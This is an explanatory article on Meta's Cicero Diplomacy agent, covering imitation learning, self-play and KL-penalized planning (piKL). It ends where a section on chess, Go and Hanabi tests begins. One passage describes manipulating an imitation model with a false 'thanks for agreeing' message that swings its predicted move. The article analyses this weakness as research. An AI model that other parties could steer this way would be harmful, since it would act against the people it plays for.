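# Cicero: planning built on human imitation in the game of Diplomacy

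## The game of Diplomacy and the ideas Cicero builds on

Cicero is an AI agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game for seven people in which players spend much of their time negotiating privately. Meta (2022) announced it on November 22, 2022 as the first AI to reach human-level performance in the game. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in the journal Science that December, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that they entered Cicero anonymously in an online league, where it negotiated in ordinary English and scored more than double the average of its human opponents. Cicero combines models that imitate how people play with a planner that searches for better moves but is penalized for straying from human habits. It uses both partly because of the rules of the game and partly because of a general problem with machines that learn by playing against themselves.

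### The rules, and why players need each other

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. Each player commands one of the European powers from the years before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply center. A power can maintain one unit, an army or a fleet, for each center it controls, so players need to capture centers to build larger forces. Russia starts with four centers and the other powers with three, which leaves twelve neutral centers to take in the early turns. Once those are taken, players can gain centers only from each other. A player who reaches 18 centers, a majority, wins outright.

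A game year has a spring turn and a fall turn, followed by a winter adjustment in which players add or remove units to match their number of centers. Both turns begin with talks, in which players can promise, threaten, share intelligence or lie. Under the rulebook of Renegade Game Studios (2023), no agreement is binding, even a written one. Players then secretly write one order for each of their units, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Chance plays no role after the players draw their countries.

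All units have equal strength, so a lone unit cannot dislodge another. Suppose Austria wants to move its army from Vienna into Bohemia, where a German army is holding, and has no other unit next to Bohemia. The attack is one against one, so it fails. But Italy has an army in Tyrolia, which also borders Bohemia. If Italy orders that army to support the Austrian move, the attack has a strength of two, so the Austrian army enters Bohemia and the German army must retreat. Italy has used its army's turn to help Austria and will presumably want something in return.

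This bargain can fail in several ways. Italy can promise the support and never write the order, and Austria won't find out until everyone's orders are revealed. Germany can attack Tyrolia from Munich, which cancels the Italian support even if the attack fails. The allies can also misunderstand each other. A support order counts only if it matches the supported unit's actual move, so Italy's order has no effect if the Austrian army heads for Galicia instead. Partners therefore have to agree on specific orders for specific units and trust each other to submit them.

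Defenders also need allies. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) describes a French army moving from Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles while a German army tries to enter Burgundy from Munich. Germany cannot stop France alone, because France has the advantage two to one. If Italy attacks Marseilles, however, it cuts the French support and neither army gets in.

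### Scores and the two forms of play

Experienced players rarely win outright, because they tend to gang up on a leader. Games usually end in a draw or at a time limit, and a scoring rule then divides the credit. Cicero's league games ended after the game year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring, in which each player's score is the square of their supply center count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts.

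| Player | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centers | 11 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 34 |
| Squared | 121 | 64 | 36 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 250 |
| Score | 48.4% | 25.6% | 14.4% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0% | 100% |

Player A holds about a third of the centers but gets nearly half the score, because squaring the center counts favors players who are well ahead. An outright winner gets 100% and the others get nothing. The seven scores always sum to 100%, so an even share is one seventh, or about 14.3%, which is the baseline for judging any agent's result. The fixed total also means that a strong agent lowers the average score of the people it plays against.

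Because the total is fixed, the game is zero-sum across all seven players, but any two of them can still share interests. B and C in the table, for example, could both have done better at A's expense. Most of the diplomacy consists of finding such shared interests before someone else does.

In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate privately in words, while in the no-press variant they only submit orders. No-press players still communicate through their orders. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) note in *No Press Diplomacy* that players offer alliances through support orders and propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. Most machine-learning research before Cicero used no-press play, which let researchers work on tactics and tacit cooperation without having to produce language.

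### Policies, imitation and value

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. For a French army in Paris, a policy might put 60% on moving to Burgundy, 39% on moving to Picardy and 1% on holding. It uses probabilities because all players move at once, and opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. In Diplomacy, an action is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units. Paquette and colleagues put the average at 26 valid orders per unit, so three units allow about 17,600 combinations and ten units about 140 trillion. No planner can examine them all, so it needs a way to propose a few worth considering.

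Human play is the obvious source of proposals. Imitation learning, also called behavioral cloning, trains a model to predict what humans did, with no reward for winning. If players in the records moved from Paris to Burgundy in six openings out of ten, the model learns to give that move a probability of about 60%, regardless of how those games turned out. For Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues obtained records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, a site where people play online. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with a total of 12,901,662 messages, or roughly 320 per game. The site removed account identities and redacted personal information before releasing the data. An earlier dataset from Paquette and colleagues had more than 150,000 games, most of them played with negotiation, but did not include the messages.

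An imitation model does not evaluate whether a move is good. A planner can do this with a value function, a model that estimates each player's expected final score from a position. If France and England have Germany surrounded, for example, the value function might estimate 28% for France, 24% for England and 3% for Germany, with the other four players sharing the remaining 45%. The planner then does not have to simulate every option to the end of the game. It can simulate one or a few turns and compare the estimates for the resulting positions.

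The last of these tools measures how far one policy lies from another. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) does this for any two probability distributions, and is zero when they are the same. For a policy π and a human policy τ, it is

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a)),

summed over all actions a. Take the Paris probabilities above as the human policy. A policy that always moves to Burgundy has a divergence of log(1/0.6), about 0.5. One that always holds has a divergence of log(1/0.01), about 4.6. So a penalty proportional to KL divergence is light for an agent that settles on one popular human choice and heavy for one that favors something people hardly ever do. Cicero's planner subtracts such a penalty from the expected score.

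### Why playing against oneself is not enough

Programs for chess and Go became superhuman through self-play, which means playing many games against copies of themselves and learning from the results. Why didn't Meta's researchers do the same in Diplomacy, without any records of human games?

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so if an opponent departs from the equilibrium, they cannot gain by it, and the player who keeps to the equilibrium cannot lose by it. This holds whoever the opponent is and however they learned the game. Given enough computing power, suitable self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium policy, which in a balanced game will not lose on average to any opponent.

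The guarantee no longer holds once players can help each other. Two drivers who meet on a road do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, so there are two equilibria. A driver who has mastered one will crash in a country that uses the other. Keeping to one side is a convention, which *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026), following the philosopher David Lewis, defines as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. Self-play will find some convention, but nothing in the process favors the one people use.

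Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, used self-play to train ten simulated agents to cross a grid of roads. In separate training runs, the agents settled on different sides of the road. They earned high rewards with their training partners but lower rewards with agents from a run that had settled on the other side. Adding a small sample of behavior from the group an agent was about to join steered self-play toward that group's convention, although the sample was too small to produce a good policy through imitation alone. Cicero uses much the same combination of imitation and self-play, with a far larger sample of human play.

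More computing power does not solve the problem, because an agent can reach a perfect equilibrium that is not the one humans play. A complex game may have arbitrarily many workable ways to cooperate, and humans use only a few of them. For example, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an agent developing its own means of communication from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

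The difficulty does not seem to come just from having more than two players, since self-play from scratch produced superhuman play in six-player poker. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest in the Cicero paper that self-play worked there because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

A better objection is that training could prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners without any human data, and this has had some success. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of the cooperative card game Hanabi, recounts that agents trained with Other-Play, a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions, scored higher with people than ordinary self-play agents did. Training against a varied population of partners has also worked in Overcooked, a game about sharing kitchen tasks. But Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that no population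 can be varied enough when there are as many equally good policies as there are for language. This seems right for an agent that has to negotiate in sentences.

Language models have since changed this argument, because they have already learned from a great deal of human writing. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested them in a toy game in which one player can use a light to tell a partner whether an animal is a cat or a dog. Gemini 3 Pro consistently took "light on" to mean cat. This worked well with copies of itself but poorly with other agents, and the mixed teams scored well below what they could have by skipping the signal. But in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write their policies as program code and refine them using only self-play. These agents set new records for coordinating with unfamiliar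 partners in two benchmark games. In Hanabi, when the researchers also gave them a written description of human players' conventions, the agents beat earlier methods at playing with an independently built bot. Self-play can evidently do more when the learner begins with human knowledge, but this is very different from self-play without human data.

### Cicero's parts and its predecessors

Each time Cicero sends or receives a message, imitation models use the board and the conversation to predict what each player is likely to do. These predictions are called anchor policies. A planner adjusts them, assuming that players want good scores but mostly stay close to human habits, and picks Cicero's own orders in response. To compare outcomes, the planner uses a value function trained through self-play, with a penalty that kept the play close to human play. Cicero's chosen orders and the orders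 it seeks from the other player form an intent, which a dialogue model turns into a message. Filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position. When the negotiation period ends, Cicero submits its most recent orders.

Most of these parts had a forerunner in no-press play:

- **2019:** Paquette and colleagues built DipNet, the first neural network to imitate human Diplomacy moves at scale. It easily beat the earlier hand-written programs.
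- **June 2020:** Anthony and colleagues, at DeepMind, started from an imitation model and improved it through self-play, repeatedly training it on approximate best responses to earlier versions.
- **October 2020:** Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, added a one-turn search to an imitation model. Their agent, SearchBot, ranked in the top 2% of no-press players on webDiplomacy.
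- **October 2021:** Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did poorly at a full table of human-like agents.
- **December 2021:** Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL, the planning method with a penalty for departing from human play.
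- **October 2022:** Bakhtin and colleagues presented Diplodocus, which used an extended piKL in both planning and self-play. Two versions of it had the best average scores among regular participants in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people.
- **August to November 2022:** Cicero played its 40 full-press league games between August 19 and October 13, and Meta announced it on November 22.

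## What copying human moves achieved and where it failed

DipNet, the no-press agent of Paquette and colleagues, is the simplest example of how a model copies human moves. Bakhtin and colleagues note that most later no-press agents kept a similar design.

### From a board to a set of orders

For each province, DipNet receives the terrain, any unit there and its owner, and the owner of the supply center. It also receives the orders from the last movement turn, which show who has been helping or attacking whom. The network then passes information between neighboring provinces in rounds. Paquette and colleagues used 16 rounds but found no gain after the eighth, probably because no two provinces are more than eight steps apart.

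DipNet then writes orders for one unit at a time, working from the top left of the map to the bottom right so that neighboring units tend to follow each other. For each unit it rules out illegal orders and gives every remaining order a probability, which depends on the board and on the orders it has already written. If o₁, o₂ and so on are the orders in a complete set a, and s is the situation, the probability of the set is

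π(a | s) = P(o₁ | s) · P(o₂ | s, o₁) · P(o₃ | s, o₁, o₂) · …

Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to a French move from Paris to Burgundy. After writing that order, it assigns 50% to a supporting order from Marseilles, so the pair has a probability of 30%. Without the first order, the support would make little sense, and the model would give it a much lower probability.

Training adjusts the model to reduce −log π(a | s), where s is a position from a human game, a is the set of orders the human wrote, and π is the probability the model gave those orders. This loss is about 1.2 for orders the model rated at 30% and about 4.6 for orders it rated at 1%. The total loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people chose each set of orders. To play, the agent either draws orders at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely order for each unit.

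Paquette and colleagues set aside 5% of their games to test DipNet's predictions. DipNet predicted a unit's order correctly 61.3% of the time when it was given the human's earlier orders for the same turn, and 47.5% of the time when it had to rely on its own earlier predictions. In the second case, it predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time. An untrained network choosing among legal orders was correct 6.6% of the time for single units and 4.2% for complete sets.

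No model could score 100% on this test, because people make different choices in the same position. DipNet's data also left out the messages from full-press games, so it often had to predict the outcome of bargains that weren't in its data.

### Copying better players

A model that matches the average player also copies the average player's mistakes. Cicero's developers dealt with this by giving the model each player's skill group as an input. As Bakhtin and colleagues explain in the supplement to the Cicero paper, they computed Elo ratings, which estimate strength from results against other players, and sorted players into five groups of roughly equal size. If the top group supports an ally in 70% of some type of position and the bottom group in 40%, the model can use the group number to predict both more accurately. During play, the developers always set the number to 5, roughly the top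 20% of players, so that the model imitated better players.

Chess researchers have taken this further, because they have far more games. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million online games. Few games exist at any exact rating, so Allie learns just two vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000, and blends them for a player rated k:

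e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

A player rated 1750 gets an equal mix of the two. Players rated 1750 and 1755 get almost the same input, so the model can learn about each from the other's games.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined what the rating changes inside Maia-2, a model that predicts human chess moves at a chosen rating. The researchers collected more than a million positions where a low rating made Maia-2 blunder and a high rating made it find the best move. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy, and this barely varied with the rating. The internal state therefore still encoded the threat when Maia-2 was imitating a weak player who would miss it. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, which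 turns the internal state into a move, the model's rate of finding the best move in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

The retraining targets were moves that Maia-2 already found at its highest rating setting, so the experiment recovered a skill the model had. It gives no reason to expect skills beyond those of the best players in the data. If Diplomacy models work in a similar way, setting the rating to 5 selects the best play the model has learned to copy but does not improve on it.

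### What imitation achieved in Diplomacy

Albert was the strongest hand-written program that DipNet beat. It estimates the chances that orders will succeed and builds trust between powers even without messages. Paquette and colleagues tested agents by playing one copy of an agent against six copies of another. A lone DipNet won 28.9% of its games outright against six Alberts, about twice an even share. A lone Albert won 5.8% against six DipNets and was eliminated in 81.3%. Dumbbot, a simpler program, won none of its 950 games against six DipNets, while a lone DipNet won 74.8% against six Dumbbots.

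DipNet also learned some cooperation by imitating people. In 10.2% of the cases where it supported another power's unit, the attack or defense would have failed without that support. The figure for people was 7.7% in no-press games and 23.6% in games with private negotiation, which suggests that people gain a lot by talking.

Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet further through self-play, and the share of decisive supports fell to 5.3%. The effect on strength was less clear. The two versions had similar ratings in a mixed tournament, but the self-play version did better in direct tests. It won 14.0% of its games against six imitation agents, while a lone imitation agent won 6.2% against six self-play agents. Self-play seems to have made the agent somewhat better at competing but worse at helping other players, and the loss matters more than the gain for an agent that will need human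 allies.

Moves learned through self-play without human data are much less human-like. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA, an agent trained this way, matched only 29.1% of people's unit orders in a set of no-press games. The gap between DORA and DipNet is wide, though the comparison is rough because DipNet's figures come from different games.

### Weaker than the players it copies

A model can predict a strong player's moves more than half the time and still play worse than that player. The clearest evidence comes from chess, where *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of models that imitate players at chosen skill levels, after finding that weakened chess engines did not play like weaker humans. The strongest Maia model learned from players rated 1900 to 1999. Jacob and colleagues report that it plays hundreds of Elo points below that level except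 at the fastest time controls. In Go, imitation agents trained on games by masters and top experts have not ranked above the middle of the expert range on online servers.

Allie provides a more direct test, because its training games covered weak and strong players in roughly equal numbers. Zhang and colleagues had it play thousands of people online, with its rating set to match each opponent's. It played about evenly with players rated below about 2100. But against opponents rated 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136, who would be expected to score about 11% against them under the Elo system. Setting its rating to 2500 and always playing its most likely move raised its performance rating only to 2260.

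One explanation is that strong players consider replies and counter-replies before choosing a move, while the imitator has to predict their choice from the position alone. When Zhang and colleagues let Allie search ahead, and search more in positions where a person would think longer, it performed at 2528 against the same class of opponents. The search used only what Allie had learned from human games, so the data already contained enough information for much stronger play.

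Research on predicting chess moves supports the same conclusion. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presented Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves, a record for chess. *Matilda* (2026) describes a system that adds calculations from a chess engine to Maia-3's predictions. This reduced prediction error by about half a percent for players rated 2500 to 2800 and by 21.9% for those rated above 3000. The top group had only 105 players, but predictions improved for 91% of them.

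Monroe and colleagues point out that networks have reached grandmaster strength in chess without search by learning from strong engines instead of from people. A single pass through a network can evidently capture a great deal of chess skill, but human moves are a poor way to teach it, since each one shows what a player chose but not what they rejected or why.

Imitators also get into situations that the players they copy avoided. A small error leads to an unfamiliar position, where the next error is more likely, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, warns that accurate imitation does not guarantee success at the task. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) shows this in a table game where players steer pegs to hit a ball. Its imitator learned to follow the ball, but after a collision it drifted to the wall, where human players hardly ever went. Training on 60 times as much data,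 with synthetic demonstrations, made it imitate more accurately but did not bring its results any closer to the expert's. A Diplomacy imitator that left a home center open by mistake would face a similar problem, because the strong players in its data seldom had to recover from that mistake.

Jacob and colleagues measured how much copying human moves hurt performance in no-press Diplomacy, using a pool of eight agents. They filled the seven seats in each game at random from the pool, so every agent faced a variety of opponents.

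| Agent | How it chooses orders | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | Imitation | 3.7% |
| DipNet RL | Imitation, then self-play | 4.7% |
| Blueprint | Imitation | 4.9% |
| Imitation policy | Imitation, with improved models | 7.9% |
| SearchBot | One-turn search on Blueprint | 13.4% |
| BRBot | Best response to Blueprint's predictions | 16.1% |
| RMBot | One-turn search on the improved models | 31.3% |
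| piKL-HedgeBot | The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 32.9% |

The imitation policy, RMBot and piKL-HedgeBot all used the same imitation model. The two bots took up to 30 of the model's most likely sets of orders for each player, then compared the resulting positions using a value function trained on human games. This raised the score about fourfold, from little more than half of an even share to more than twice an even share. The model was already proposing good orders, but its probabilities didn't show which ones were good. The scores come from games against a pool of programs that included several strong search agents, so they don't show how the imitation policy would do against people.

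### When an imitator can beat its sources

Jacob and colleagues also note that the weakest Maia models seem to play better than the people they copy, probably because individual mistakes average out. Suppose three players each find the right order 60% of the time and otherwise make one blunder that the other two don't. A model trained on all three assigns a probability of 60% to the right order and about 13% to each blunder, so it never blunders if it always picks the most likely order.

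The effect depends on how the model picks a move, which programmers control with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift them toward the most likely moves. If a policy gives 60% to Burgundy, 39% to Picardy and 1% to holding, a temperature of 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them, which raises Burgundy to about 70%. A temperature of 0.1 raises it to nearly 99%.

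Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a low temperature is necessary in a simple version of the problem. They assume that k players face the same positions and contribute equally to the data. A perfect imitator sampling at temperature 1 then earns the average of the players' expected rewards:

R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k.

A model that imitates a group of players performs at their average level, so it cannot beat the best of them. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model favor the most common moves, which works something like a majority vote and can produce better play than the best player's.

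They tested this by training chess models on games by players below a rating limit. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that limit. The researchers suggest that its data was less varied, and they did find less variety in the moves its players chose in common positions. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but random errors don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The 2000 player also knows things that a vote among weaker players can't supply.

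This fits the results for Maia and Allie. Removing scattered blunders helps most at low ratings, where there are many of them. Near the top, the remaining errors are more often shared by many players or come from not calculating far enough. In the Diplomacy pool, the imitation policy played at a temperature of 0.5 and DipNet at 0.1, so both already had some of the benefit of voting, but they still scored poorly.

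Voting is only one way to surpass a source. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three, which they tested by training language models on text from simulated experts about a fictional world:

- **Denoising** is the voting effect. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.
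- **Selection** works when experts write mostly about what they know. The model can then outdo every one of them even if the non-experts share the same misconceptions.
- **Generalization** means combining facts that no single expert held together. This was much harder. The model reached 34% on such questions, against 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

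Diplomacy players are less able than writers to stick to what they understand, because they must submit orders every turn. Conditioning the model on player ratings partly makes up for this by letting it imitate stronger players. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills, and Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence of solutions beyond those of human experts. An imitator can therefore be better than most of the people it learned from, but neither study gives reason to expect imitation alone to produce new strategies.

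### Mistaking a sign of agreement for its cause

In full-press Diplomacy, imitation has a further weakness, because the model also reads messages and other players can use them to influence its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example from early in a game, with their imitation model playing England. England's opening has prepared it to carry an army across the North Sea, and the model assigns about a 94% probability to landing the army in Norway. Russia would much prefer England to go elsewhere, since Norway borders the Russian center of St. Petersburg. So Russia writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" Although England never agreed to this, the model now assigns an 85% probability to landing in Belgium.

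According to the researchers, the model mistakes a correlation for a cause. In human games, players usually send thanks for a convoy to Belgium after a real agreement, which leads to both the thanks and the convoy. The model correctly learns from the game records that the thanks are a good sign the convoy will happen, but sending them does not create the agreement.

An example with invented numbers shows the error. In 1,000 recorded games with this opening, England agrees to go to Belgium in 100. Russia sends thanks in 80 of those, and England keeps its word in 72 of the 80. In the other 900 games, Russia sends false thanks twice, and England ignores it both times. England therefore went to Belgium in 72 of the 82 games where Russia sent thanks, or 88%. A model that learns this figure describes the records correctly, but it will overestimate how often England goes to Belgium when a Russian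 player notices that the message seems to work and sends it every time.

The model could have detected the trick from the conversation, since it contains no agreement. But the records include so few false thanks that the model has had little chance to learn that the missing agreement matters. More games of the same kind would probably not help much unless they included many more players trying the trick.

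An imitation agent also doesn't distinguish between predicting a move and choosing one. It plays whatever it predicts a person in its seat would play, so anyone who can change the prediction can change the move. An outside observer could reasonably take Russia's thanks as evidence of what England has decided, but England has no use for such evidence because it makes the decision itself.

The researchers picked the Norway example, a single position, to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often the trick would work. But they found a similar pattern in simulated games. Against six imitation agents, an agent's score rose with the number of messages it sent, and the content of the messages made no visible difference. In the human records, players who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well, so the imitation agents responded to friendly messages with friendly moves,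 whatever the sender was doing on the board. Cicero's planner guards against this by also estimating each move's value.

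## Planning with a penalty for departing from human play

Cicero's planning method, piKL, compares the positions that different orders lead to and penalizes each player for departing from typical human play. The penalty addresses a weakness of the previous search agent.

### SearchBot: search without a penalty

Gray and colleagues built SearchBot around an imitation model called the blueprint. On each turn, the blueprint proposed candidate sets of orders for each of the seven players, usually five times as many sets as the player had units. SearchBot tried combinations of these candidates. It continued the game from each combination for two or three movement turns, with the blueprint choosing every player's orders, and then used a value function to estimate the final scores.

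SearchBot chose among the candidates using an algorithm called regret matching. A player's regret for an action is the extra score the player would have collected by choosing that action in every iteration so far. The player's next policy divides the probability among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to those regrets. For example, regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. All seven players' policies are updated together, so each gradually becomes a response to the others.

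Search made a large difference. In 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6%, nearly twice an even share. Most of those games used a different scoring rule for draws, and under sum-of-squares scoring its average would have been 30.9%. Two top finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention also tried to exploit the bots, each playing alone against six copies of the same agent. Over 35 games per agent, the humans averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot.

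The researchers also looked for weaknesses in SearchBot by training an agent to beat it. SearchBot was too slow to train against directly, so they used a fast but weaker imitation of it. The agent scored at least 42% against the imitation, compared with at least 54% against the blueprint. The researchers think SearchBot itself is almost certainly much harder to exploit than the imitation.

SearchBot's main problem in cooperating with people was that it made little use of the human probabilities. It used them to select candidate orders and to simulate later play, but not to choose among the candidates. A set of orders that people write 60% of the time had no advantage over one they write 0.1% of the time. If the rare set looked slightly better, SearchBot would expect other players to choose it, and could plan around support that no human would give.

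### The objective and the rule that follows from it

Jacob and colleagues put the human probabilities into the objective itself. In piKL, each player tries to maximize

U(π) = u(π, π₋) − λ · D(π‖τ),

where

- π is the player's own policy, and π₋ stands for the policies of the other players;
- u is the player's expected final score, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- τ is the anchor policy, which imitates human play;
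- D(π‖τ) is the KL divergence of the player's policy from the anchor;
- λ is the anchor strength, which is zero or more.

With λ at zero, only the score matters. With a very large λ, the player simply follows the anchor policy.

For values of λ between these extremes, the best policy has a simple formula. Suppose the other players' policies are fixed for the moment, and let Q(a) be the expected score from action a. The player then wants to maximize

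Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)).

Now define a new policy π* by multiplying each anchor probability by exp(Q(a)/λ) and dividing by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(a) = τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ·log Z − λ·D(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on the player's choice of π. It is a penalty for differing from π*, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

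The formula is easier to read as a comparison between two actions:

π*(B)/π*(A) = (τ(B)/τ(A)) · exp((Q(B) − Q(A))/λ).

The first factor is the odds in human play, and the second adjusts them for the difference in value. If B is worth λ more than A, the odds of choosing B over A are e (about 2.7) times the odds in human play. The anchor strength λ is therefore measured in units of score, and a sensible setting depends on the game's scoring scale. In Diplomacy, a λ of 0.01 corresponds to one percentage point of the final score.

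### An example with two actions

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.02 more, or two percentage points of the final score.

| Anchor strength λ | Factor by which B's odds rise | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| No planning | 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.003 | 786 | 99% |

A two-point difference barely changes a human habit at λ = 0.1 but far outweighs it at λ = 0.003. The two actions become equally likely at a λ of about 0.009.

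At λ = 0.01, the planner still chooses the worse action, A, about half the time because the penalty for always playing B would exceed the gain. Always playing B would raise the expected score by 0.020 over always playing A, but its KL divergence from the anchor is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, so the penalty is 0.023. After subtracting the penalty, the player would do slightly worse than by following the anchor. Playing B 45% of the time gains only 0.009 but has a penalty of 0.004, which leaves a net gain of 0.005.

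The same arithmetic shows how planning can protect an agent from being deceived by Russia's false thanks. After that message, the imitation model gave a landing in Belgium a probability of 85%. Suppose the other 15% all went to Norway, and landing there was worth two points more. With λ at 0.003, the planner would choose Norway 99% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it would do so only 18% of the time, so a planner that stays very close to human play is almost as easy to deceive as the imitation model.

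An action with an anchor probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, however high its value. The planner can raise the probability of moves that people rarely make, but it cannot choose moves missing from its list of candidates.

### How the search runs

The other players' policies are not actually fixed, since they are planning too. The search therefore has to find policies for everyone at once. piKL-HedgeBot, the no-press agent of Jacob and colleagues, does this in a loop:

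1. For each player, the agent takes up to 30 of the sets of orders that the imitation policy rates most likely, along with their probabilities.
2. It draws one candidate for each player from that player's current policy.
3. For each player, it keeps the other six draws as they are and tries every candidate in turn. The rules of the game determine the next position, and the value function estimates the player's final score from there.
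4. It averages each candidate's estimates over all iterations so far. This average is Q(a), and the agent uses it to recalculate every player's policy.
5. It returns to step 2. After 512 iterations, it averages the policies from all of them and uses the result to choose its own orders.

Drawing the other players' orders at random keeps the computation manageable. Seven players with 30 candidates each have about 22 billion joint choices, but one iteration evaluates at most 210 of them. The agent also saves time by looking only one turn ahead. Its developers trained the value function to predict SearchBot's estimate after several more turns, so the agent does not have to simulate those turns.

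In step 4, the full version of the algorithm uses a slightly different formula from the one above:

π(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + λ·log τ(a)) / (λ + κ)].

The extra term κ, which shrinks over the iterations, keeps the early policies from reacting too strongly to averages of only a few draws. If κ is set to zero, the formula reduces to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ). Bakhtin and colleagues report in the supplement to the Cicero paper that this makes little practical difference. If λ is set to zero instead, the formula becomes Hedge, a standard algorithm that ignores the anchor.

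An invented example shows how the penalty helps players coordinate. Two allies can each attack Munich or Warsaw, and each gains five percentage points if they pick the same target. People choose Munich 80% of the time. Without a penalty, both attacking Munich and both attacking Warsaw are equilibria with equal scores. With λ at 0.05, the only equilibrium is one in which both allies choose Munich about 90% of the time. With λ at 0.01, there is also a second equilibrium in which both choose Warsaw about 96% of the time, and the early random draws can determine which one the search finds. A strong enough penalty therefore selects the convention that people use, which self-play alone could not do, while a weak penalty makes that convention more likely but does not guarantee it.

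### What the proofs guarantee

Jacob and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between piKL's average policy and the anchor has an upper limit inversely proportional to λ. A player who follows the anchor incurs no penalty, so departing from it is worthwhile only if the new policy raises the expected score by at least λ times its KL divergence from the anchor. This gain cannot exceed the range of scores in the game, so the divergence cannot exceed that range divided by λ.

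This limit holds for any number of players, but it is very loose. With scores from 0 to 1 and λ at 0.1, it allows a divergence of 10, which is enough to always play an action that people choose once in 22,000 times. The actual divergence in the two-action example at that λ is 0.002. Raising λ lowers the limit, as intended, but experiments are needed to find out how human-like the play is at a particular λ.

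As the iterations go on, each player's average regret, which now includes the penalty, approaches zero. In a game with any number of players, the overall pattern of play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed policy while the others kept playing as they did. This condition is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because it allows the players' choices to be correlated through the shared history of the search.

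In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium of the game with penalties. They are also close to an equilibrium of the original game, where a player could gain at most λ·log(1/p) by switching policies, with p being the smallest probability in the anchor policies. If the rarest candidate has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound is about 0.02 for λ = 0.003 and 0.69 for λ = 0.1. Bakhtin and colleagues later proved in their paper on Diplodocus that the policies in the latest iteration converge as well, so averaging is not necessary in such games.

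Diplomacy has seven players and gets only the weaker guarantee. Nothing in the theory shows that piKL will play it well against people.

Treating the result as a model of human behavior has some precedent, though. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL converges to what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. An anchor based on human play also allows some mistakes to be more common than others for reasons unrelated to their severity, such as habit.

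### Tests in chess, Go and Hanabi

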